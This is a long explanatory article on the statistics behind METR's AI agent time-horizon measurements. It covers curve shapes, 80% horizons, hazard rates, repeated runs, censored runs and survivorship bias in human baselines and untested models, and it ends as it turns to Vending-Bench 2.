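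The result also affects claims that one agent is more reliable than another. With a shared slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every agent, so the 80% horizon adds no information about an agent beyond the 50% horizon. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the factor is ten on the standard curve, but about five with a shared slope and less than five if the short tasks count as passed. A few slips on easy tasks are therefore probably the main reason the model looks able to do long tasks but unusually erratic.

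### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results. They kept the shared slope but replaced the logarithm of task length with a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces joined smoothly, which they constrained never to fall. All 26 AIs share this spline, so it gives a single conversion from human time to difficulty for AI. METR had already tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each model, and these predicted no better than the shared-slope curve.

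Nguyen and Fithian's second model adds item-response theory, the statistics behind many school exams. An exam board can use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together, without relying on the examiner's expectations of which questions are hard. METR uses the same form of model but bases difficulty only on how long a task takes a human. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, difficulty also depends on the task's family and on the task itself, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty.

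The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. In 83% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task, the runs either all pass or all fail. That figure would be about 60% if runs were independent, as the shared-slope curve assumes. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of eight different tasks.

The spline is close to a straight line outside the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's chart still shows a rise from 4 minutes to 15 as the same height as a rise from one hour to nearly four. The time people spend on instructions and submission probably contributes to the flat stretch, because it adds minutes without adding difficulty.

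Nguyen and Fithian checked both models by fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Both models scored better than the shared-slope curve on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, broadly the GPT-4 generation, and the new horizons for some of these AIs fall outside METR's published intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the correction changes the account of past progress more than the ranking of current AIs.

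Another of their results is more favourable to METR. The item-response model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't refer to human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than the new model's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore measure ability well but give the wrong number of minutes in places.

The labels could go wrong again for longer tasks. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty levelled off between a day and a month, a small improvement could move an agent's horizon from a day to a month, while if it rose more steeply, real progress would barely lengthen the horizon.

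### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

METR reports the 50% level first because it is the easiest to measure. But few people would hand over work to an agent that fails half the time, so readers often turn to the 80% figures. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that the 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

The argument depends on tasks of the same length differing in difficulty. Suppose an agent attempts three one-hour tasks and passes the easy one 98% of the time, the typical one 80% and the hard one 20% (invented figures). Its average over all three, which Moss calls the marginal rate, is only 66%, because the hard task's pass rate is 60 percentage points below the typical task's, while the easy task's can be at most 20 points above it. The marginal 80% horizon must therefore be shorter than an hour. This gap between the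 typical and marginal rates does not arise at the 50% level. Rates of 94%, 50% and 6% average 50%, because the easy task's rate is as far above the typical rate as the hard task's is below it.

Moss fitted an item-response model to METR's data and estimated a marginal 80% horizon of about six minutes for the best models of the time. Someone handing over an arbitrary one-hour task needs the marginal rate. METR staff who replied to the post agreed, but objected to the claim that METR's figures describe a typical task. METR fits its curve to every run on every task of a given length, so for the invented agent the curve would reflect the 66% rate and have a flatter slope to match. Moss accepted that the description was wrong, but doubted that METR's curve gives a proper marginal rate either.

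METR's later work allows a more direct test. One of its alternative methods estimates the success rate at each length from the results of tasks of similar length, without assuming a logistic shape. The resulting estimate is a marginal rate by construction. With this method, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is a little over an hour, close to the logistic curve's figure and about ten times Moss's estimate for slightly earlier models. Those models were weaker, but by much too little to explain the gap.

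The most likely cause is errors in the task lengths. METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. If an expert estimates that a three-hour task takes one hour, it looks like an unusually hard one-hour task. Moss's model treats such errors as real variation in difficulty, which widens the spread and lowers the marginal rate. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model that separates tasks with measured times from the rest, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss was right about which rate matters, but for METR's own tasks, the published 80% horizons are more likely to be too short than ten times too long.

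*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that METR-based 80% horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those implied by data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. Naam's METR-based figures are converted from a broader index of AI capabilities rather than measured, and work inside a company is messier than METR's self-contained tasks. The gap is therefore little evidence that METR fitted the wrong curve, but it is a good reason not to use an 80% horizon to decide which jobs to give an agent.

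### Replacing the fixed level with human reliability

Another critic rejects fixed success levels altogether because people fail long tasks too. When Kwa and colleagues fitted their curve to the human baselines, including failed attempts, people had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. Extending that curve to month-long tasks gives a human success rate of about 3%, so it seems odd to say that an AI falls short of human level until it passes half of them.

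The critic's alternative is the longest task on which an agent is still at least as reliable as a person. If the agent has horizon *h*ₐ and slope βₐ, and people have horizon *h*ₚ and slope βₚ, the two curves cross at the length *t* where

log *t* = (βₐ log *h*ₐ − βₚ log *h*ₚ)/(βₐ − βₚ)

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of about 0.84, compared with 98 minutes and 0.56 for people. GPT-5 is more reliable than people on short tasks, but its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The two curves cross at about four and a half hours, where the predicted success rate is about 36% for both. When the horizon is defined as this crossing point, the best models' horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with about every seven months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

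Most of that difference is arithmetic. The two lines meet at a shallow angle, so a small shift in either line moves their crossing point a long way. If the slopes stay the same, the crossing length grows in proportion to *h*ₐ raised to the power βₐ/(βₐ − βₚ). With GPT-5's slopes the power is about 3, so doubling the ordinary horizon multiplies the crossing length by eight, which is three doublings. If the ordinary horizon doubled every seven months, the crossing length would double about every 2.3 months, without the agents improving any faster.

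The measure breaks down when the slopes are nearly equal. Opus 4.5 has almost the same slope as the human baselines, so its crossing length is 444 billion minutes, about 845,000 years. At that length both curves predict a few successes in a million attempts. The critic warns against taking this number seriously and treats it as a sign that the model has caught up with METR's human baselines at every practical length.

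Even that conclusion depends on how hard the people tried. METR's payment scheme rewarded contractors for guessing quickly or giving up early and moving on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Some also lacked the expertise a task required. Kwa and colleagues consider the human horizon artificially low for these reasons, since people paid for up to eight hours of work should have a horizon of around eight hours. The critic calculates that if better-motivated people succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% given by the fitted human curve, the crossing length for Opus 4.5 would drop from 845,000 years to 36 minutes.

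For many purposes, it is more useful to know whether agents are more reliable than people on long tasks than whether they reach a 50% or 80% success rate. METR's baselines cannot show this, because METR collected them to measure how long people take when they succeed. Making the comparison would require paying people to keep working until they finish, on tasks long enough for the agents' and people's success curves to cross within the data. Even then, a curve fitted across different tasks would not show when in a task an agent tends to fail, because, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out, it cannot separate changes during a task from differences between tasks.

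## What a success curve says about failure during a run

METR records whether each run passed, but not when a failed run went wrong. An agent that fails an eight-hour task may have made its fatal mistake in the first five minutes or the last five, and the success curve would look the same either way. The timing affects how to supervise an agent left working for a week. A check after the first hour would catch most mistakes if they come early, but the later hours need more supervision if mistakes become more likely as the work goes on. Several researchers have tried to recover this timing from the success curve with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a patient's death or a machine's failure.

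A survival curve, S(*t*), gives the chance that something has not failed by time *t*. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something still working will fail in the next short stretch. If 100 of 1,000 machines break in the first hour and 90 of the remaining 900 break in the second, the hazard is unchanged, because a tenth of the working machines broke each time. If only 45 break in the second hour, the hazard has halved. The hazard is −S′(*t*)/S(*t*), the rate at which the curve is falling divided by its current height. A constant hazard λ gives S(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*).

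To apply this to agents, researchers treat passing a task of length *t* as surviving for *t*, where *t* is the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent takes. A doctor can follow the same patients from month to month, but METR observes each task at only one length. Reading its success curve as a survival curve therefore requires the large assumption that an eight-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for seven more hours.

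### A half-life for agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours passes half of its 12-hour tasks, a quarter of its 24-hour tasks and an eighth of its 36-hour tasks.

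If the half-life is *T*, the horizon at success rate *p* is

*t* = *T* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5)

For an 80% success rate, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. With a half-life of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3.9 hours. For 99%, the ratio is 0.0145, so the horizon is about 10 minutes.

Ord proposes that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. It would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from their own mistakes.

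The evidence for a constant hazard was modest. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two. METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25 times its 50% horizon, fairly close to the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. People did not follow the pattern. Their 50% horizon was an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put their success rate at about 6% by 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

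### Hazards that appear to fall

The next simplest model is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out:

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

The scale *s* stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape κ (kappa) sets how the hazard changes over time. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's model. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does in an ageing machine. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. With κ at 0.6, every doubling of the time survived cuts the hazard by about a quarter.

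Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found κ below 1 for every model and for people. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had better values of *s*, but their κ was no lower. Hamilton interpreted this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while models make random errors throughout.

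These fits changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The choice of κ makes a large difference away from the 50% point. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

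| Curve (12-hour 50% horizon) | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 40-hour tasks | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, κ = 1 | 94% | 10% | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 86% | 24% | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 | 76% | 34% | 34 minutes | half a second |

A lower κ is therefore neither better nor worse overall. It means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones.

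METR's results are not enough to determine which family of curves is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven, and the two had similar errors in METR's own cross-validation. But according to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

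Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low, human-like κ because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. But its κ was similar to that of other models, which he found puzzling and attributed to noisy data.

### The same curve from a mixture of tasks

A falling curve of this kind does not show that the hazard falls during any task. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1.0 per hour. The success rate on tasks of *t* hours is then

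S(*t*) = ½e^(−0.1*t*) + ½e^(−*t*)

| Task length *t* (all figures invented) | Success rate | Share of successes on easy tasks | Combined hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 64% | 71% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 48% | 86% | 0.23 |
| 5 hours | 31% | 99% | 0.11 |

The combined hazard starts at the average of the two rates and falls by four fifths within five hours, although no task's hazard ever changes. The agent fails the hard tasks early, so by hour five almost every surviving run is on an easy task and the combined hazard is close to the easy tasks' 0.1. Someone who fitted a Weibull curve to these success rates would find κ below 1 and might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

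Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He pointed out that the human curve might also mix people of different abilities, which would make the human hazard seem to fall.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, proves that a κ fitted to the success curve sets only a lower limit on *k*, the Weibull shape within each task. Zhao gives every task the same *k* but multiplies each task's hazard by its own difficulty factor. Variation in these factors lowers the κ of the combined curve. A fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a *k* of 0.6, 1 or 2, which means a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and a wide spread of difficulty, the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than most of Hamilton's values for AI models.

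METR's logistic curve has the same limitation. If its slope is 1 or less, some mixture of constant hazards reproduces it exactly. In Zhao's model, a slope above 1 rules out constant hazards and implies a rising hazard, but the slope is too unstable to be strong evidence. Zhao's estimate for GPT-5 is 1.11 on METR's older task suite and 0.79 on the newer one. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between the explanations, because they predict identical success rates at every task length.

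### What repeated runs can identify

Running the same task several times does provide new information, because the task's difficulty stays the same while chance varies. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks, with 20 runs per model on each task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 58% of single runs. If every task had been equally hard, its chance of passing one 20 times in a row would have been about 1 in 50,000, but the benchmark's estimate was 47%. Astra must therefore pass a large share of the tasks almost every time and fail many of the others most of the time.

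In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) recommend checking for this gap before treating repeated runs as independent. Hidden differences between runs, including in task difficulty, make it more likely that all runs succeed and less likely that at least one does than if the runs were independent.

The gap reveals a mixture, but it does not yet say whether the hazard rises or falls. Zhao's remedy is to compare how the chance of one success and the chance of two successes change with task length. If a task has difficulty factor *Z*, the chance of passing it once is exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*). The chance of passing it twice is the square of that:

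exp(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*) = exp(−*Z*(2^(1/*k*)*t*/*s*)^*k*)

The right-hand side is the chance of passing once at a length of 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. The equation holds for every value of *Z*, so it also holds for the average over any mixture of easy and hard tasks. Passing twice at one length is therefore as likely as passing once at a length 2^(1/*k*) times as long. This factor, called the stretch here, is exactly 2 if the hazard is constant, more than 2 if it falls and less than 2 if it rises.

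In the invented mixture, the agent passes 48% of single runs on two-hour tasks and passes both of two runs on 34% of those tasks. Its single-run success rate also falls to 34% at four hours, so the stretch is 2, which correctly indicates that the hazards are constant. If all tasks were instead equally hard and the hazard fell as in the table, the single-run success rates would be the same, but the agent would pass both runs on only 48% × 48%, or 23%, of the two-hour tasks. The single-run rate doesn't fall to 23% until nearly eight hours, so the stretch would be almost 4.

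Zhao applied this method to METR's public records of individual runs, covering 33 models on the older suite and 20 on the newer one. The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. Runs launched together may break this assumption, for example if they share a faulty server, which would make the hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches at least an hour apart.

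| Model and task suite | Stretch, from runs in different batches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, older suite | 1.23 | 1.09 to 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older suite | 1.35 | 1.12 to 1.73 |
| GPT-5, newer suite | 1.36 | 1.17 to 1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, newer suite | 1.48 | 1.21 to 2.07 |

Converted into task lengths, Zhao's estimates of 1/*k* imply that GPT-5 is about as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass a 74-minute task once. If the hazard were constant, the longer task would have to last two hours.

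No model on either suite had an interval entirely above 2, so the repeated runs don't support the claim that hazards fall during a task. On the older suite, all five of the strongest models had intervals entirely below 2, which suggests that the hazard rises. Results on the newer suite are less consistent. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those five had intervals entirely below 2. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks with measured human times, none of the ten models had an interval entirely below 2.

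A stretch below 2 can also arise because an agent consistently passes some tasks and consistently fails others. If it always passes some and always fails the rest, two successes are as common as one and the stretch is 1, whatever happens during the runs. METR's data are close to this extreme, since one model's runs on the same task usually all pass or all fail. The time a task takes humans may be only a loose guide to whether an agent can do it. Zhao's model would then show a steeply rising hazard even though the agent was not becoming less reliable as it worked. This explanation seems at least as likely as a true rise, and Zhao concludes that METR's data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

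The method also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks and that the logistic curve has the right shape. Random errors in measured task lengths would usually raise the stretch, so correcting for them would strengthen the case for a rising hazard. Correlation between runs would lower the stretch, and Zhao's check for correlation was too weak to rule out a serious problem on the older suite. Even so, the analysis removes the main support for Ord's revised view, because a mixture of tasks would produce the low values of κ anyway.

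### Watching errors step by step

Experiments that score every step avoid much of this guesswork. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All the turns were equally hard and the models didn't need to plan, so longer tasks differed from shorter ones only in the number of turns.

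All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the hazard in the strict sense rises. Models with more than 200 billion parameters mostly avoided this decline.

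Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy further, even for those large models, as though they were continuing a pattern of mistakes. This second effect starts after the first error, so it cannot affect when that error occurs. It matters on real tasks because an agent can often repair one mistake but not a growing number of them. Asking models to reason in writing before answering did not remove the effect, but Qwen3 models trained specifically to reason did not show it. Most leading models now have such training, so the experiment is better evidence of how failures can build up than of how often they do today.

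The hazard can also rise because later steps are harder. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a ledger of 400 records. At each step, the model had to update a counter, add two numbers, and flag any record code it had seen before. The hazard for flagging repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The hazard for copying and adding stayed roughly level, and the model made no errors updating the counter in 8,000 steps.

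Part of the rise in errors came from harder questions, because codes that repeated after 150 or 300 steps were harder to recognise and could appear only late in the ledger. The model missed codes that repeated after 5 or 40 steps no more often in the second half than in the first. The rest of the rise came from false alarms, which went from 1 in the first half to 39 in the second. A single hazard for the whole task would not show that one skill was getting worse while another was perfect.

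The model that had counted perfectly went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. In another test, Serval changed the count by 10 in the model's earlier answer, and the model carried the error forward every time. Repeating the correct count before each message fixed the error within two steps.

### From hour-long tasks to week-long ones

Results on short tasks are a poor basis for predicting success on long ones. Suppose an agent passes 95% of its one-hour tasks. If the hazard is constant, it will pass 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, of 40-hour tasks. With κ at 0.6 it will pass 63%, and with κ at 1.5 almost none. One-hour results cannot distinguish between these forecasts, because all three curves give 95% at one hour.

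Extrapolating from longer tasks narrows the range of forecasts. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon, the three curves in the earlier table give success rates between 10% and 34% on 40-hour tasks. But METR's suites have no week-long tasks to check these figures against, so the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. The forecast also assumes that difficulty keeps rising with human time in the same way, which Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect.

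With enough long tasks, testers could measure the success rate at 40 hours directly, without knowing whether a mixture or a changing hazard produced it, but the cause matters when someone wants to improve that rate. Suppose the invented agent, which has an 18% chance of passing a ten-hour task, hands over perfectly to a fresh copy after five hours. If the tasks are a mixture with constant hazards, the chance stays at 18%. If all tasks are equally hard and the hazard falls as the agent settles in, the fresh copy starts at the high early hazard, and the chance drops to 31% × 31%, or 9%. If the hazard rises during a run, a fresh copy would help.

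The same uncertainty affects the decision to try again. After one failure on a two-hour task, the agent's second attempt has a 48% chance of success if all tasks are equally hard. In the mixture, the chance is 25%, because a task the agent has already failed is more likely to be one of the hard ones.

Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, such as the first hour, the first four hours and all of a longer project. Inserting errors on purpose would show whether agents recover from them. Such tests would measure what happens as a task continues, instead of assuming that a long task is a short one continued.

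## Runs, people and tasks that drop out of the count

Longer tests also lose more data. A run that lasts days is more likely to hit a spending or time limit than one that lasts minutes, and people give up on ten-hour jobs more often than on ten-minute ones. Some long tasks have no successful human attempt from which to measure their length, and some agents never take a long test. Survivorship bias is the error caused by leaving failures or dropouts out of the data. Because these losses grow with task length, they particularly distort comparisons between short and long tasks.

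### Runs that reach a limit

METR stops each run at a limit on tokens and time. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), every run is scored as a pass or a fail, so an agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a sound solution fails. This hardly matters for two-minute tasks, but it lowers success rates on long ones and so shortens the time horizon. Leaving these runs out would overstate the horizon, because the remaining long runs would mostly be those in which the agent worked quickly. METR reduces the problem by checking afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. But if someone wants to know what an agent can do for $50, a run cut off at that budget is a real failure.

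In other cases a cut-off run gives partial information. If an agent was still on course when its tokens ran out after three hours, the tester knows it would have lasted at least that long, but not how much longer. Statisticians call this censoring. Medical researchers face it whenever a trial ends with some patients still alive. Their standard method is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Applied to agents, it includes each run in the calculation only for the time it was observed.

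Suppose an agent looks after an online shop for eight hours, and a run fails when the agent makes a mistake it can't undo. Testers start eight runs. Three fail, two run out of tokens early, and three are still going at the end.

| Hour (all figures invented) | What happens | Runs still going just before | Estimated chance of lasting beyond this hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One run fails | 8 | 7/8 = 88% |
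| 3 | One run hits the token limit | 7 | 88% |
| 4 | One run fails | 6 | 88% × 5/6 = 73% |
| 5 | One run hits the token limit | 5 | 73% |
| 6 | One run fails | 4 | 73% × 3/4 = 55% |
| 8 | The test ends | 3 | 55% |

When *d* of the *n* runs still going fail at the same moment, the tester multiplies the estimate by 1 − *d*/*n*. A run that stops at its token limit doesn't lower the estimate, but it leaves fewer runs in the count, so each later failure lowers the estimate by more.

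Cruder methods give different answers. Counting the two token-limited runs as failures gives a survival rate of 3 in 8, or 38%. Dropping them gives 3 in 6, or 50%, and counting them as survivors gives 5 in 8, or 63%.

Testers often want an average time as well. Averaging the three failed runs gives four hours, which is far too low because it omits every run that didn't fail. The median can't be calculated either, since the survival curve never falls to 50%. The tester can instead calculate the restricted mean survival time, which is the average time a run lasts when time beyond a chosen cut-off doesn't count. It equals the area under the survival curve up to the cut-off, which here is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.875 + 2 × 0.729 + 2 × 0.547, or about 6.3 hours. The result can never exceed the cut-off, so comparing an eight-hour test with a week-long one requires using the same cut-off for both.

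The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that runs that were cut off had the same prospects as those that continued. Token limits probably violate this assumption, because an agent stuck in a loop uses up its tokens faster than one making progress. The 55% estimate would then be too high. The true figure for these eight runs would be 38% if both token-limited runs would have failed, and 63% if both would have lasted. When many runs are cut off, reporting these two bounds is safer than relying on the estimate.

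The method also suits running a shop better than a coding task, where a run can end early because the agent has succeeded. A finished run cannot fail later, so treating it as censored would mean estimating how often agents would fail if they never finished, which is an odd thing to measure. For such tasks, a clearer approach is to report the share of runs that have passed, have failed or are still going at each hour.

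### Waiting for a marshmallow

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applies these methods to 84,540 runs of a test based on the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which psychologists offered small children one treat now or a larger reward for waiting. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or claim one marshmallow, which ended the run. Waiting to the end earned two. The researchers tested eight models under 64 combinations of conditions, varying the age and appetite in the agent's assigned role, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before deciding. Runs without a claim count as censored at step 20.

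Averaged over all the combinations, 82.4% of runs never claimed. About 6% claimed at the first opportunity, making up roughly a third of all claims, and the risk of a claim was low after that. The restricted mean was 16.5 steps out of a possible 19, since the steps are numbered from 0 to 19. The survival curve ends at 82%, so it has no median, and the median of 17 steps given in the paper is probably an average of medians from separate conditions.

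The models failed at different times, which a final success rate would not show. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made most of its claims in the first few steps, while claims from Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small rose a second time after step 14. The assigned role mattered even more. Telling an agent it was a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of a claim at any given step by 8.65. When the researchers removed the roles, nearly every run lasted to the end. The test therefore measures role-play at least as much as consistency, and the models are small or old, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

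Censoring is easy to handle here because it happens at the same step in every run, whatever the agent is doing. But the curve stops at step 20, so the study doesn't show whether the same agents would wait for 40 steps.

Survivorship bias also appears within the experiment. During a run, the share of an agent's companions that have already claimed can only rise. But the average of this share across agents still waiting sometimes fell, because agents in groups with many early claims were more likely to claim too, which removed them from the average.

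Bogdanov and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of agents that claimed. They found contradictions in 1.89% of the quarter with the densest reasoning and 0.43% of the quarter with the least dense. On this basis, they warn against treating elaborate reasoning as a sign of reliability. But the comparison leaves out all the agents that waited, so it can't show whether agents that reason more are more likely to claim.

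### People who did not finish

METR's human data have a similar gap. In the 2025 study, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the shortest tasks, but in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer ones. METR leaves out the failed attempts, and the people who finish a hard task tend to be the ones who found it quick, so long tasks look shorter than they are. As a result, METR underestimates the time horizon of agents that pass them.

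Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in eight, and the other two stop at eight hours without a working solution. The geometric mean of the successful times is four hours. If the other two had finished just after they stopped, the geometric mean of all four times would be about 5.7 hours, and higher if they had needed longer. METR acknowledges that using survival analysis to account for unfinished attempts would increase its task lengths.

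METR drops the failures because people often fail for reasons that don't apply to AI systems. Some failures came from the missing expertise and the payment scheme described earlier. Other people gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. To work out how the chance of success rises with time on every task, METR would have needed many more attempts than it could collect.

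The case for dropping an attempt depends on why it failed. An attempt by someone without the relevant skill gives little information about how long a skilled person needs. The case is weaker when the attempt failed because the task required a lucky guess, since an agent would need the same luck. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates models in such cases and may also underestimate the pace of improvement.

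Counting every failure also has problems. It gives people the 50% horizon of about an hour and a half mentioned earlier, which Kwa and colleagues warn against comparing directly with the models' horizons. Such a comparison would suggest that OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals in April 2025.

METR counts a run as a failure when the agent gives up, but would discard a human attempt that ended the same way. When its researchers read 32 of o1's failed runs, they classified 16 as premature abandonment. This difference in treatment is defensible when the human attempts serve only to set task lengths, but in a contest between people and agents, giving up should count the same for both.

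In November 2026, ErnestScribbler calculated that including the discarded attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%, so a four-hour horizon would become 5.1 to 5.9 hours. The right correction is smaller if many of the failures came from boredom or missing expertise, and could be larger if people quit early because they could see that a task would take very long.

The same re-analysis allows for uncertainty in the human times, including uncertainty from the small number of attempts per task and from tasks with no successful attempt. This widens the confidence intervals by the 14% mentioned earlier. Hiring contractors who were all faster or all slower than the skilled person METR intends to measure would matter more. If they differed from that person by as much as individuals typically differ, horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

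Doubling times change by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks by the same factor moves every model's horizon together. But ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling times by making the longest tasks look too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

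### Tasks without a human time

Somebody had completed every task in the 2025 study at least once, but many of these people were staff or worked under different conditions, so METR left their attempts out of the baselines. It therefore had to estimate the length of the 21 tasks mentioned earlier. In an online discussion of METR's data, Barry recalls hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates came within a factor of three of the measured time. This second-hand figure is roughly in line with METR's own finding that 80% fall within a factor of four.

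Removing these tasks would leave mainly long tasks that people can finish in a working day, which would probably be easier for agents than typical long tasks. Keeping them means using the overestimated lengths described earlier, which make agents' horizons too long. Discarding failed human attempts, however, makes the horizons too short.

The two errors may be similar in size. METR's correction for noisy estimates of task length lowers the horizons of the best models of early 2026 by about 30%, and including the failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Applying both corrections gives horizons between 10% below and 3% above the published ones. This check is rough because the corrections come from different analyses and partly concern the same tasks. Errors in estimated lengths probably matter more now that METR has added the much longer tasks that Newsroom America reported in November 2026.

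METR wrote 71 tasks that take up to about thirty seconds, then excluded five because more than one person had failed them. It applied no such rule to long tasks, many of which most people failed. Some of the five were probably badly written, and removing them was sensible. But nearly everyone can do the remaining short tasks, which makes the fall in success from short tasks to long ones look slightly steeper.

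### Models that nobody tested

In May 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR has limited capacity, tends to prioritize evaluations used to assess risks from autonomous AI, and warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It also publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. The strongest models may be the hardest to include because METR's task suite at the time gave unreliable results above 16 hours. When such a model is missing, the longest published horizon is shorter than that of the best model available.

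Selective testing can also make long tasks look easier than they are. In an invented example, ten agents take a short test, but only the best three take an expensive long one, and they pass 40% of its tasks. If the other seven would have passed 5%, the average for all ten would be about 16%. Comparing the ten agents' average on the short test with the three agents' 40% would greatly understate how much harder the long test is. The simplest remedy is to compare scores on the two tests using only the agents that took both.

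### Averages when some businesses collapse

Dropouts matter most when the result is a sum of money, because one failed run can cancel the gains of several others. Vending-Bench 2, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

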